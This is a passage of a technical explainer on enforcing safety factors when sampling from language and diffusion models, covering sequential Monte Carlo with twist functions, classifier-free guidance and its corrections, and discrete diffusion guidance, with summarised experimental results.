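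Suppose the twist function wrongly gives A a value of 0.3 but gives B the correct value of 0.8. The total weights are then 27 for A and 8 for B, so A has 77% of the weight, and resampling leaves 77 A particles and 23 B particles. Reweighting at the second token corrects the mistake, because a safe ending multiplies a particle's weight by 1/0.3 after A and by 1/0.8 after B. About 7.7 A particles and 18.3 B particles end safely, and "A, safe" has 52.9% of their total weight. The average final weight is 0.17, which equals Z.

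Without look-ahead, ψ is 1 until the end, so the first token changes no weights. Only about 17 particles survive the last step, 9 with A and 8 with B. This is the same as drawing 100 complete outputs and keeping the safe ones.

Correct prefix values alone do not improve on this in the toy case. About 43 particles now survive, but each surviving A particle has eight times the weight of a surviving B particle, so the effective sample size is still 17. The loss comes from the proposal, which keeps drawing unsafe second tokens. If a mask blocks those tokens, all 100 particles survive with equal weights. Even with the wrong value for A, the mask gives an effective sample size of 75.

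### Learning the twist function

For most safety factors, a network has to learn the twist function from examples. Zhao and colleagues compare four ways to train it.

The simplest way to estimate the prefix value is to train a classifier, as in an earlier method called FUDGE. The base model finishes many partial outputs, the safety factor labels the results, and the classifier learns to predict the label from the partial output. A perfect classifier would output the prefix value. The completions must come from the base model, because another model's completions would have a different average factor.

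A second classifier method, SIXO, trains a network to tell apart partial outputs from the target and partial outputs from the base model. For an ideal classifier, the odds are the ratio of the two probabilities, which is the prefix value divided by Z. Dividing by Z does no harm because Z is a constant and cancels in later weights.

Soft value regression, borrowed from reinforcement learning, uses the fact that a prefix's value is the average of the values one token later. It trains log ψ(s) towards the logarithm of that average, computed from the network's current estimates. For a finished output, it trains log ψ(s) towards log φ. This needs no samples from the target distribution, but errors near the end of an output can spread to earlier tokens.

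Zhao and colleagues' own method is contrastive twist learning. At every length t, the twist function defines a distribution over partial outputs, proportional to p(s|x)ψ(s). Training minimises the sum over t of

KL(target's partial outputs ‖ twisted partial outputs)

Each update raises ψ on partial outputs from the target and lowers it on those that the current twist function weights highly. The KL divergence is taken in this order because it then heavily penalises giving too little probability to partial outputs that are likely under the target. A twist function that did this would make SMC drop good particles early.

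Contrastive learning needs samples from the target. If the base model is often safe, rejection sampling supplies them. Otherwise the program can run SMC with the partly trained twist function and weight the results by the true factor. Measured by KL divergence, contrastive learning was the best of the four methods on two of Zhao and colleagues' three tasks, and SIXO was the best on the third.

### The twist-induced proposal

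A learned twist function can also improve the proposal. The twist-induced proposal draws the next token with probability proportional to p(v|x, s) × ψ(s followed by v). Zhao and colleagues prove that this choice minimises the variance of the next incremental weight, which becomes

(sum over v of p(v|x, s) × ψ(s followed by v)) / ψ(s)

This is the same whichever token the program draws. With a single particle, the procedure is local reweighting with estimated prefix values. SMC adds weights that record the error in the estimates. Computing the proposal requires a network that scores all 50,000 next tokens in one pass. A separate safety classifier usually can't do this, so the program draws the last token using an approximate factor, then corrects the weight with the true factor.

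Zhao and colleagues tested the proposal on a rare event. They had a small model trained on children's stories continue "Once upon a time, there was a", and targeted text that a classifier rated more than 99% likely to be toxic. They sought harmful text because it is useful for testing and training safer models. Rejection sampling could need hundreds of thousands of draws to find such text.

Importance sampling from the base model generally found no such text. SMC with learned twists found it using the base model as the proposal and many particles, while the twist-induced proposal needed orders of magnitude fewer. With the twist-induced proposal, resampling made no visible difference, because the proposal already used all the information in the learned twists. A builder who can use this proposal should therefore try it with importance weights alone before adding resampling.

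### SMC with grammars and program checks

Loula and colleagues write the twist function by hand instead of training it. They split the safety factor into a fast part, a grammar that masks tokens in the proposal, and a slow part, a check on the partial output that enters only through the weights. They tested this on four tasks:

- Goal inference: translate a description of a block-stacking goal into a formal planning language. The check simulates a known correct plan and tests whether the result fits the partial goal.
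- Molecules: write a new drug-like molecule in a text notation. The check tests chemical rules that the grammar can't express, such as how many bonds an atom may have.
- Data science: write Python code for a problem from the DS-1000 benchmark. The check runs the partial program on a test case and looks for errors, but doesn't compare the output with the right answer.
- Text-to-SQL: turn a question into a database query. The check tests whether each column belongs to the table named in the query.

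The base model was Llama, with 70 billion parameters for data science and 8 billion for the other tasks. The scores below are accuracy, except for molecules, where they measure drug-likeness from 0 to 1. Every weighted method used ten particles. The data science task used no grammar, because the model already wrote valid Python.

| Method | Goal inference | Molecules | Data science | Text-to-SQL |
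|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.063 | 0.132 | 0.213 | 0.531 |
| Mask | 0.086 | 0.189 | – | 0.559 |
| Mask and weights | 0.083 | 0.228 | – | 0.597 |
| Mask, weights and resampling | 0.401 | 0.205 | – | 0.596 |
| Mask and check | 0.289 | 0.392 | – | 0.581 |
| Mask, weights and check | 0.257 | 0.404 | 0.346 | 0.618 |
| Full SMC | 0.419 | 0.577 | 0.407 | 0.620 |

Full SMC had the highest score on every task, though its lead on text-to-SQL was negligible. Correcting the mask's distortion with weights helped least, adding about four points on text-to-SQL and having no significant effect on goal inference. Loula and colleagues suggest that masking distorts these formats less than it distorts ordinary prose.

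Most of the improvement came from the checks and from resampling, in proportions that varied by task. For molecules, resampling did not help without the check. On goal inference, resampling with the grammar alone came within two points of full SMC. But with a 1-billion-parameter model, the check raised the goal inference score from 0.052 to 0.125.

SMC with five particles also scored higher than importance sampling with fifty on two tasks. The scores were 0.224 and 0.218 on data science with an 8-billion-parameter model, and 0.552 and 0.389 on molecules. On goal inference, increasing the number of particles from five to fifty raised full SMC's score from 0.319 to 0.611.

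The same 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.285 on data science with ten particles, more than the 70-billion-parameter model scored without SMC. The comparison favours SMC, because the larger model was run without the check. The checks took between 0.0003 and 0.031 seconds per token. That time excludes most of the added computation, which comes from generating ten outputs instead of one.

#### Closeness to the target

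Loula and colleagues also asked whether the better methods sample more accurately. For each method, they averaged the logarithm of the mean final weight over 100 runs. This is a lower bound on

ln Z − KL(method‖target)

Since ln Z is the same for every method on a given problem, a higher figure suggests a smaller divergence. A hard factor makes the divergence infinite if all particles can fail, so the researchers repeated failed runs and adjusted for the acceptance rate.

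On all four tasks, methods that corrected the mask's distortion came significantly closer to the target than the mask and check alone. Resampling improved the results significantly further on data science and goal inference. Across problems, more complete methods also gave answers weights that better predicted their scores. For molecules, the correlation between weight and score rose from 0.22 with the mask and weights to 0.57 with the check added and 0.83 with resampling added.

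The divergence estimates cover only one problem per task, and the lower bound may be tighter for some methods than for others. For molecules, resampling raised the score from 0.404 to 0.577 but did not significantly change the estimated closeness to the target, so more accurate sampling can't explain all of the gains.

### How the particles fail

SMC can discard a good partial output because of one misleading score. If one of ten particles has weight 20 and the others have weight 1, the effective sample size is 2.1, and resampling makes about seven copies of the heavy one. *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) found that this often happens early in reasoning tasks, because reward models give overconfident scores to first steps that reveal little. In a safety system, SMC could discard a reply that opens with an alarming list of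 overdose symptoms before it reaches the advice to call a doctor.

Copying also reduces variety. *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability* (2026) scores particles by how certain the model is of its next tokens, and warns that one brief change in this noisy signal could make every particle follow the same flawed reasoning. Variety shrinks even when the scores are equal. If a program resamples ten particles at every token, they will typically all descend from a single particle after about 20 tokens. Practical systems therefore resample only when the effective sample size is low. The effective sample size doesn't measure the variety lost in resampling, because it returns to N as soon as the copies have equal weights.

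Making the resampling probabilities more even slows the collapse. To keep the same target, the program must then give each copy its original weight divided by the product of N and the probability used to draw it.

The hardest case is a reply that looks harmless until one last detail makes it dangerous, because no score of the partial text can help much. With the base model as proposal and no look-ahead, SMC then has the same yield as rejection sampling. If Z is 0.001 and we run 100 particles, there is a 90% chance that all of them fail. Loula and colleagues note that, for importance weighting in general, the number of particles needed for a good approximation grows exponentially with KL(target‖proposal).

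### Looking ahead by finishing the output

If a classifier can judge only complete replies, the program can estimate a prefix value by finishing the reply a few times and averaging the scores. *Sampling for Quality* (Markovic-Voronov, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses such trial completions to counter the duplication that resampling causes. Its method runs SMC with 16 particles and a reward for the text so far. After resampling, it proposes a new last block of text for each duplicate with a low reward. A Metropolis–Hastings step accepts or rejects the proposal using two trial completions of each version. Blocks are 64 tokens for code and 512 for mathematics and science.

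They compared this with SMC that used the same rewards but no look-ahead and no repair step:

| Model | Test | Base model | SMC without look-ahead | SMC with look-ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | HumanEval | 32.9% | 78.7% | 87.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH-500 | 49.8% | 71.0% | 79.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GPQA | 27.8% | 32.3% | 38.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | HumanEval | 32.9% | 75.0% | 85.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH-500 | 49.6% | 75.6% | 78.2% |
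| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GPQA | 27.8% | 38.4% | 42.4% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | HumanEval | 41.5% | 62.8% | 78.1% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | MATH-500 | 36.2% | 51.6% | 60.4% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | GPQA | 33.3% | 38.8% | 42.4% |

On 82 HumanEval tasks, plain SMC reached 73% accuracy with 16 particles and did not improve with more. With look-ahead, accuracy kept rising as particles were added and reached 94%, at about 144,000 tokens per task.

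The HumanEval scores need some caution because unit tests determined both the reward and the final score, which gave the method help that a user with a new problem might not have. Both versions of SMC had this help, so the gap between them is more informative than the gap to the base model. But the experiment added look-ahead and the repair step together, so it can't show which one mattered.

The scores also don't show that the sampling is accurate. The SMC stage and the repair step aim at different target distributions, and the program repairs only some of the particles, so the final outputs are not guaranteed to converge to either target. This may not matter to a builder who only wants correct programs, but a safety argument that relies on the target distribution would need both stages to use the same one.

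### How accurate the twist function has to be

Two theoretical papers from 2026 study how good an approximate twist function must be to avoid needing an exponential number of particles. Zhu and Lu (2026), in *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, measure the function's quality by the Bellman error ε, which requires its estimate for every partial output to lie within a factor of 1 + ε of the average estimate one step later. They also assume that the estimate never changes by more than a factor L in one step.

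Without any limit on ε, some problems require work that grows like L^(2T/3), where T is the number of steps. With the limit, the worst case still grows like (1 + ε)^(2T/3). For 1,000 steps, this expression is about 4 × 10²⁷ when ε is 10%, but only 2 when ε is 0.1%. The Bellman error therefore has to shrink in proportion to 1/T.

Zhu and Lu prove that SMC then works in polynomial time. With the base model as proposal, a total variation distance of at most δ is guaranteed by

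N ≥ L⁶ × T × (1 + ε)^(6(T−1)) / (2δ)

The formula shows why late signals require so much computation. Suppose a soft factor exp(reward/β) has rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1. If the reward becomes known only at the last token, L can be 22,000, and L⁶ is about 10²⁶. A hard factor violates the assumption because the score drops to zero when an output fails.

The same paper shows that with a single particle, local reweighting with the estimated values gets within 2Tε of the target in total variation. An error of ε = 0.1% per step over T = 100 steps gives a bound of 0.2, which more computation can't reduce without a correction. With SMC, halving the permitted distance doubles the required number of particles. A Metropolis–Hastings correction over complete outputs needs only a fixed number of extra rounds for each halving, so it is the better choice when a builder needs very high accuracy.

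Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, replace the worst-case error with an average one. Let C be the largest factor by which one step can raise the true prefix value. Let D be the largest chi-square divergence, over all steps, between the true and the estimated distribution of partial outputs. This divergence is the average ratio of true to estimated probability over true draws, minus one. For H steps,

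total variation distance ≤ H × √(C × (D + 1) / N)

This bound requires the estimates to be accurate only on average, but a few extreme underestimates can make D so large that the bound is useless. For such cases, Golowich and colleagues prove a second bound, which holds for any M ≥ 1. It replaces D + 1 with M and adds, for each step before the last, the probability that a partial output drawn from the target has a true probability at least M times its estimated probability. A few extreme underestimates have little effect on this bound if those partial outputs are rare under the target.

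The first bound is demanding even with perfect estimates. With C = 2 and 100 steps, a distance of 0.1 requires two million particles.

Golowich and colleagues prove that standard SMC needs on the order of √H particles even with perfect estimates, while an algorithm that accepts or rejects each new token by its estimated value needs only one. They add this rejection step to SMC to avoid the extra particles. When estimates are off by a constant factor, the number of particles needed by any particle method that doesn't look ahead grows at least slightly with H.

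Their experiments support the theory's account of sampling error. One test used a model's answers to one prompt as the base and its answers to another as the target. Both C and the error in the estimates predicted how far SMC's output was from the target. On MATH-500, SMC with 32 particles beat best-of-32 on most problems. But a larger estimated divergence often went with higher accuracy on the problems, so a builder can't use final scores to judge a twist function's accuracy.

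### What holds with a finite number of particles

With any number of particles, SMC never returns an output that its own hard factor forbids, because such an output has weight zero. If every particle ends up with weight zero, the program has to refuse or start again. The estimate of Z is also right on average for any number of particles, so it exceeds k times the true value with probability at most 1/k. It can still be far too low in most runs.

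The returned output follows the target distribution exactly only in the limit of infinitely many particles. In the toy case with the wrong value for A, the program with the twist-induced proposal and a mask at the last token returns "A, safe" 77.1% of the time with one particle, 56.4% with ten and 53.3% with a hundred, compared with 52.9% under the target. Outputs from the same run may also share an opening, so a builder who needs independent samples has to run the algorithm again for each one.

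Resampling also removes best-of-n's guarantee that any harm is at most n times as likely as under the base model. A bad twist function can favour the same harm at every resampling step. With ten particles and the base model as proposal, five rounds of resampling can make an output up to a million times as likely. The final weights can't correct this if every surviving particle has the same harmful opening.

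An outer rejection step can make the result exact with finitely many particles. The program runs SMC, accepts the run with probability equal to its estimate of Z divided by a fixed cap, and otherwise starts again. The expected total weight of each output is proportional to its target probability, so an accepted output follows the target exactly, provided the estimate never exceeds the cap. Golowich and colleagues use a version of this step to make the error fall exponentially with the number of particles, but they assume that every estimated prefix value is within a known factor of the true one. For masked particles without look-ahead, a cap of 1 is always safe, but the program then accepts a run with probability Z on average, which is no better than rejection sampling.

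## Guidance in diffusion models

Most image generators are diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image over many small steps, often 50 to 100, so they have no next token to reweight. At each step, guidance adds the gradient of a safety score, or of a second model, to the gradient that the base model follows. Z drops out because it is a constant and has zero gradient. The normalisation problem remains, however, because guidance has to act on noisy images, and noise changes the product.

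### Diffusion sampling and the score

To train a diffusion model, developers add Gaussian noise to real images at many levels, from barely visible to overwhelming. For each noise level t, a network learns the score, which is the gradient of the log-probability of the noised images. The score points in the direction that raises a noisy image's log-probability fastest. For a one-dimensional Gaussian with mean 0 and variance v, the score at y is −y/v, which points towards the mean and is larger in magnitude when the variance is small.

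Sampling starts from pure noise and follows the score while the noise level falls. The two standard samplers are DDPM, which adds a little fresh noise at every step, and DDIM, which is deterministic given its starting noise. With exact scores and very small steps, both reproduce the distribution of the training images.

### Why Z seems to vanish

The logarithm of the target distribution is log p(y|x) + log φ(x,y) − log Z(x), where y is now an image. Z(x) doesn't depend on y, so taking the gradient with respect to y removes it:

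score of the target = score of the base model + gradient of log φ(x,y)

*Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) traces the first widely used version of guidance, classifier guidance, to Dhariwal and Nichol (2021). This method trains a classifier on noisy images and adds the gradient of the classifier's log-probability, multiplied by a strength γ, to the diffusion model's score.

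Classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans introduced, needs no separate classifier. It runs the diffusion model with and without the prompt and combines the two scores:

guided score = γ × score with prompt + (1 − γ) × score without prompt

The intended target of guidance is p(y|x)^γ × p(y)^(1−γ), divided by its normaliser. This is the base model p(y|x) times the soft factor (p(y|x)/p(y))^(γ−1), which favours images that fit the prompt unusually well. At γ = 1 there is no guidance, and the image model Stable Diffusion XL defaults to γ = 7.5. Bradley and Nakkiran (2024), in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector*, note that without guidance even large models tend to produce incoherent images that don't follow the prompt. Almost all text-to-image systems therefore use guidance, so people who add a safety factor usually add it to a model that already has guidance.

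### Where the error returns

The sum of scores is correct for clean images, but the sampler needs the score at every noise level. For example, the normalised product of two standard Gaussians, each with variance 1, is a Gaussian with variance 0.5. After adding noise of variance 1 to samples from this product, the distribution the sampler should follow has variance 1.5. Adding the two models' scores gives a variance of 1 instead, because each model has learned its own noised distribution, with variance 2, and multiplying two such Gaussians halves the variance.

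At a noisy value y, the correct score is −y/1.5, but the two scores sum to −y, so the sampler pulls towards the centre 1.5 times as strongly as it should. The error disappears at zero noise and approaches a factor of two at very high noise.

The correct guidance follows from the same argument as the exact next-token rule. For a noisy image yₜ, let V(yₜ) be the average safety factor of the clean images that the base model would produce from it. The target's probability for yₜ is then p(yₜ|x) V(yₜ)/Z(x), so

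correct score = base score + gradient of log V(yₜ)

The normalising constant Z cancels here at every noise level. The difficulty is V, which is a different average for every noisy image. In the Gaussian example, with one Gaussian as the base model and the other as the factor, the base score at unit noise is −y/2 and the gradient of log V is −y/6. They add up to the correct score, −y/1.5. Adding the second model's score, −y/2, instead of −y/6 makes the guidance term three times too strong.

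Ordinary classifier guidance uses the right quantity when φ is the probability that a judge passes the clean image and the classifier learns to predict that verdict from the noised image. The classifier's ideal output is then V(yₜ), so guidance with γ = 1 is exact apart from errors from training and finite step size.

This no longer holds when γ is raised. If half of the clean images that could come from yₜ pass and half fail, V is 0.5. For γ = 2, the target's factor is φ², which equals φ when φ is 0 or 1, so V should still be 0.5, but guidance uses 0.5² = 0.25. The gap between these values varies across noisy images, so their gradients differ too.

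### What guidance samples instead

Bradley and Nakkiran worked out the result exactly for a one-dimensional example. The model without a prompt has variance 2, and with the prompt it has variance 1. Their formulas give these variances for the finished samples:

| Guidance strength γ | Intended product | DDPM | DDIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| 7.5 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.01 |

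Both samplers produce too little variety, and at γ = 7.5 the variance under DDIM is about 21 times too small. The choice of sampler affects the distribution only when guidance is used. In a second example with two well-separated clusters, guidance also shifts the samples away from the target's mean, and the DDIM samples are lopsided.

Bradley and Nakkiran also prove that, for very small steps, guided DDPM is equivalent to alternating a DDIM denoising step, which uses the prompt but no guidance, with a Langevin step. The Langevin step is a small random move with a drift along the score of the product of the noised distributions with strength 2γ − 1. Many Langevin steps at one noise level would bring the samples close to that product, but guidance takes only one per level, so the samples don't converge to it.

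*What does guidance do?* (Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues, 2024) studies an example that resembles a hard safety factor. Two classes of data occupy separate intervals, one to the left of zero and one to the right, and guidance steers the sampler towards the right-hand class. Every point in the right-hand interval belongs to that class, so the factor is 1 there and 0 elsewhere. Raising the factor to a power doesn't change it, so the target is the same for every guidance strength γ. But as γ grows, the samples crowd towards the end of the interval farthest from the other class.

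If the two classes are safe and unsafe images, strong guidance removes the unsafe images and most of the ordinary safe ones. It leaves only the safe images that look least like anything unsafe.

Chidambaram and colleagues also prove that if the learned scores have any error, strong enough guidance can push samples outside the data's support. The path first overshoots the edge of the interval and then returns. The model has seen little data beyond the edge, so its error there can be large even when its average error is small, and this can stop the path from returning. Their rule of thumb is to use the strongest guidance at which the path doesn't swing out and come back.

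#### A closed formula

In November 2026 Pfrommer and colleagues gave an exact formula for a case with several modes, meaning distinct kinds of image that fit the same prompt. They model the images for a prompt as a mixture of Gaussians whose centres are equally far from a common midpoint. A single Gaussian at that midpoint stands for the images without a prompt, because models without a prompt tend to produce cruder images. Under DDIM, the guided distribution is then the product of two parts:

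- An enlarged mixture, in which guidance multiplies each centre's offset from the midpoint by γ, and the variance around each centre by γ. This exaggerates whatever distinguishes each mode.
- A weight exp(−(γ−1)/(2γ) × r²), up to a constant, where r is the size of the starting noise that leads to the image. The weight is highest for the image that the sampler would produce from zero noise, so guidance favours images near that one.

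The proof uses the fact that multiplying the sampler's motion by γ gives the correct motion for the enlarged mixture if the starting noise has variance γ. The actual sampler starts with variance 1, and the weight is the ratio of the two starting distributions.

The two parts combine to give exactly the intended product when there is only one mode, but not when there are several. For example, if two well-separated modes in one dimension have 60% and 40% of the unguided images, the result implies shares of 76% and 24% at γ = 7.5. The intended product would give 95% and 5%, because it raises the ratio of 1.5 to the power 7.5. So guidance can be too narrow in one respect and too even in another, and no single change of γ will fix both.

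Pfrommer and colleagues describe the mode collapse as bounded, because the exponent (γ−1)/(2γ) never exceeds one half. The bound limits how tightly the images can cluster, but a minority mode can still lose most of its share. In the same 60/40 example, the smaller mode falls to 4% of images at γ = 50.

Pfrommer and colleagues tested the predictions on Stable Diffusion 1.5, FLUX-Klein-9B and their own ImageNet models. For some prompts, the unguided images split almost evenly between two modes, such as an animal facing left or right. The mode that appeared in the (nearly) zero-noise image became more common as γ rose, but the other mode did not vanish. The theory assumes that images with and without a prompt have the same variance around their centres, which they call unrealistic.

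### The Feynman–Kac correction

Extra Langevin steps can correct guidance, but they are exact only in the limit of infinitely many steps. Skreta, Akhound-Sadegh and colleagues (2025), in *Feynman-Kac Correctors in Diffusion*, instead keep the guided steps as they are and attach a weight to each image. They write down how the product of the noised distributions changes as the noise falls, subtract the change that the guided steps already produce, and put the rest into the weight. For classifier-free guidance, the change in the log-weight over a short time dt is

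½ σ² × γ(γ − 1) × ‖score with prompt − score without prompt‖² × dt

where σ is the amount of fresh noise in the sampler. The last term is the squared distance between the two scores, so it measures how strongly the model with the prompt and the model without it disagree about the current noisy image. When γ is above 1, images on which they disagree gain weight.

This counteracts the loss of variety in Bradley and Nakkiran's example. There the two scores on clean data are −y and −y/2, and their squared difference, y²/4, grows with distance from the centre. Guidance pulls the samples too close to the centre, and the weights are larger for those that stayed farther out.

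For a plain product of two models, the change in the log-weight is σ² times the inner product of the two scores. In the example with two standard Gaussians, this change again grows with distance from the centre. The weighted samples still have variance 1 at unit noise instead of 1.5, but they follow the product of the noised distributions down to zero noise, where that product is the intended one. Only the final distribution has to be correct, as in SMC with a wrong twist function.

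Computing the weights requires no further runs of the network, since the sampler has already computed both scores. Only the ratios between weights matter, so Z cancels again. The program uses the weights as in SMC, resampling a batch of images in proportion to their latest weights after each step in a chosen interval.

#### Results

Skreta and colleagues tested the correction on Stable Diffusion XL with eight prompts that each asked for two objects in two colours. They generated 16 images per prompt and scored them with three automatic metrics. CLIP measures how well an image matches its prompt, ImageReward predicts human preference, and GenEval checks the objects and colours.

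| Method | γ | CLIP | ImageReward | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary guidance | 7.5 | 36.71 | 0.87 | 0.16 |
| Correction as derived | 5.5 | 36.72 | 0.94 | 0.27 |
| Reduced correction | 5.5 | 37.85 | 1.13 | 0.28 |

The correction as derived made almost all images in a batch identical, even in large batches. The researchers therefore ran a batch of 64 to get one image, which takes 64 times the computation. They also tested a reduced version, in which they divided the log-weights by a constant and resampled during only part of the run. This left about 16 distinct images in a batch of 1,024. The reduced version scored best, but it no longer samples from the product because its weights are altered. The test also didn't include a comparison with choosing the best of 64 ordinary images, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from better sampling.

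Stronger evidence comes from a physics problem with a known answer. The task was to sample the positions of 13 interacting particles at a lower temperature than the model was trained at, which means raising the model's distribution to a power. At the lowest temperature in the main test, the correction cut the error in the distribution of distances between particles from 0.189 to 0.048 with one sampler, and from 0.108 to 0.047 with another. The error in the distribution of energies fell by more than half with the first sampler. With the second, that error rose slightly by one metric and fell by another.

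The researchers also multiplied two models to design molecules that bind to two proteins at once. For the plain product, the correction hardly changed the predicted binding score, from 69.0 to 69.8. For the squared product, it raised the score from 68.1 to 75.5 but lowered the diversity of the molecules from 0.88 to 0.81.

### SMC with a safety factor

A builder can apply SMC to a safety factor in the same way, with noisy images as particles, estimates of V as the twist function, and guidance as the proposal. Every DDPM step is a Gaussian draw with a known mean, so the program can correct for guidance by dividing the base model's probability for the step by the guided sampler's.

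*Theoretical Guarantees for SMC-Guided Diffusion Sampling* (Strasman, Cardoso and colleagues, 2026) bounds the total error of such methods. One part of the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√M, where M is the number of particles. Adding particles does not reduce the other parts, which come from the learned scores, the size of the denoising steps, the starting noise and the estimates used in place of V. In a test on a mixture of Gaussians, the error of the approximate samplers fell at first as M increased, then levelled off.

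The bound depends on how accurate the scores are on the noisy images that guidance favours. A model can be accurate on typical images but inaccurate on these, and if a prompt rarely produces a safe image, the model may be inaccurate on the safe ones. Mistakes in early steps matter less than the same mistakes in late steps because later steps partly correct them, whereas in token-by-token generation an early token stays in the text. The theorem also requires all weights to be above zero, so it doesn't cover a hard factor.

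#### Does the number of particles have to grow?

*Stein Guidance without Gradients* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a one-dimensional example as an objection to SMC for diffusion. In the example, SMC resamples N particles after each of n steps, and the total variation distance between a returned sample and the target is proportional to n/N. Going from 50 steps to 1,000 would therefore take 20 times as many particles for the same accuracy. Each resampling adds some random error, which later reweighting turns into a lasting bias. Poor value estimates aren't the cause, because their error per step shrinks like 1/n, the condition under which Zhu and Lu proved that SMC works in polynomial time.

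The example shows a problem with frequent resampling more than with small steps. Strasman and colleagues treat the two separately in their analysis, so a program can take 1,000 denoising steps and resample at only 20 of them. Resampling only when the effective sample size is low also makes resampling less frequent. With either method, the weights become more uneven between resamplings, especially if the estimates of V change quickly.

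Zhu and colleagues avoid resampling altogether. Their method works as follows:

1. From the current noisy image, compute the average next image under the base model.
2. Draw some noise. Add it to that average to make one candidate, and subtract it to make another.
3. Estimate V for both candidates, and keep one with probability proportional to its estimate.
4. Multiply the path's weight by the average of the two estimates, divided by the estimate for the current image.
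5. After the last step, accept the whole path or keep the previous one by the Metropolis–Hastings rule, comparing the weights of the two paths.

The average in step 4 estimates the normaliser of a single step. Using opposite noise for the two candidates cancels most of the random error in this estimate. The method needs no gradients, so it works with a safety classifier whose internals are inaccessible. Zhu and colleagues prove that the error falls faster than any power of the number of proposed paths, with a bound that doesn't grow with the number of steps. They assume that all estimates of V stay above a positive minimum, which again excludes hard factors.

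In one experiment, a diffusion model proposed actions for a simulated hopping robot, and a second network rated them. The target distributions favoured highly rated actions, putting 30%, 60% or 80% of their probability on those rated in the top 10% under the original model. The table gives the average error in the distribution of ratings, measured as the largest gap between cumulative distributions.

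| Method | 30% target | 60% target | 80% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired candidates, no correction | 0.217 | 0.280 | 0.404 |
| SMC, 32 particles | 0.050 | 0.109 | 0.182 |
| Paired candidates, 32 complete paths | 0.031 | 0.070 | 0.113 |

The acceptance step produced most of the improvement, so local guidance on its own was a poor sampler here. The experiment covers only eight states of one simulated robot.

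The results on images are harder to interpret. With Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 40 prompts, the method's average ImageReward was 0.83 with two candidates per step, compared with 0.35 for SMC with four particles. The method's score fell to about 0.35 with four candidates, although using more candidates should make the sampling more accurate. The method also generated 11 complete paths per image.

### Diffusion models for text

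Diffusion also works for text. Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues (2026), in *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model*, describe the common masked version, which starts with a row of blanks and fills in several tokens at each step. There are no gradients with respect to tokens, so guidance multiplies probabilities and has to normalise them. For a next version s of the text,

guided probability of s ∝ base probability of s × (classifier's probability for s)^γ

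For a single token, the program can add up the products over the vocabulary. But if each step may change any of 100 tokens, every step needs a sum with as many terms as the one for Z, the normaliser that dropped out of the gradient.

Classifier-free guidance avoids the long sum because both versions of the model predict the tokens of one step independently, so the program can multiply and normalise the predictions at each position separately. But the finished text still doesn't follow the intended product distribution because, as with images, multiplying two partly masked distributions gives a different result from masking their product.

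#### Exact guidance for each token

*Iterative Exact Discrete Guidance for Energy-Based Sampling* (Qian, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) builds on discrete guidance matching, an exact rule that also works one position at a time. For each candidate token, the rule takes the average factor, given the current noisy text, of finished outputs with that token in that position. It multiplies the model's prediction for the token by this average and divides by the sum of these products over the vocabulary. Z is the same for every candidate, so it cancels. With exact averages and small enough steps, the outputs follow the target distribution.

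A network has to learn these averages from samples, and Qian and colleagues show when this becomes difficult. Their bound on the sampling error grows like 1/√E, where E is the effective sample size divided by the number of draws from the base distribution. For a hard factor, E equals Z. In the two-token example, with Z = 0.17, the same training error would contribute 2.4 times as much to the bound as with perfect overlap, and with Z = 0.0001 it would contribute 100 times as much.

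Their remedy is to reach the target in stages. For a soft factor exp(−energy), they first multiply the exponent by a small number, then increase that number to 1 over the stages. The program chooses each stage so that E stays above a threshold, then trains on samples from the stage before. They tested the method on a 4 × 4 grid of magnetic spins, which has only 65,536 states, so they could compare the results with the exact distribution. Their method had smaller errors than the other neural samplers on every measure of the distribution. They started from uniformly random states, so it remains open how well the method works with a language model as the base.

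#### Estimating the normaliser of each step

Yadala Chanchu, Abdulsamad and Naesseth (2026), in *Discrete Diffusion Inference-Time Control with Nested Sequential Monte Carlo*, estimate the step's normaliser by sampling. For each particle, their program draws M candidates for the next version of the text. It weights each candidate by the twist function's value after the step divided by its value before the step, then keeps one candidate with probability proportional to its weight. The average of the M weights estimates the normaliser and becomes the particle's weight.

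An earlier algorithm with the same name left out the division, so it multiplies each particle's weight by the twist function again at every step. As a result, it samples from the wrong distribution even with infinitely many particles. The two formulas look almost the same, and text from the faulty one may still score well, so builders could miss the error unless they check this line in the code.

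Their test steered a small model towards toxic text, which is a hard case because the model rarely writes it. They used 15 harmless openings and generated 150 continuations per method. The main comparison used four particles and, for the nested methods, eight candidates each:

| Method | Toxic continuations |
|---|---|
| Base model | 0.3% |
| Best-of-n | 2.2% |
| SMC with the base model as proposal | 25% |
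| Nested SMC | 39% |
| Nested SMC that looks ahead before resampling | 40% |

In a separate test with eight particles, looking ahead before resampling made a clear difference only for long text. Over 300 tokens, it raised the toxic share from 30% to 47%. Looking ahead lets the program give copies of a good particle different continuations, so the batch keeps more variety.

Reversing the sign of the reward would steer the model away from toxicity. This is easier because the model is already non-toxic 99.7% of the time, so rejection sampling would need only about one try. The experiment is more informative about prompts where the base model is rarely safe. The figures measure how often high-reward text appears, but not whether it appears in the right proportions.

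### Steering images away from unsafe content

Image systems often use guidance in reverse. The model runs with an additional prompt that lists unwanted content, such as "nudity, violence", and the sampler subtracts the direction towards that content:

safer score = score with the user's prompt − γ × (score for unsafe content − score without a prompt)

By Bayes' rule, the term in brackets is the gradient of log P(unsafe|y), where P(unsafe|y) is the probability that image y is unsafe. Subtracting it corresponds to the factor 1/P(unsafe|y)^γ. A builder who wants the base model's distribution over safe images needs a different factor, 1 − P(unsafe|y). For γ = 1, the two compare as follows:

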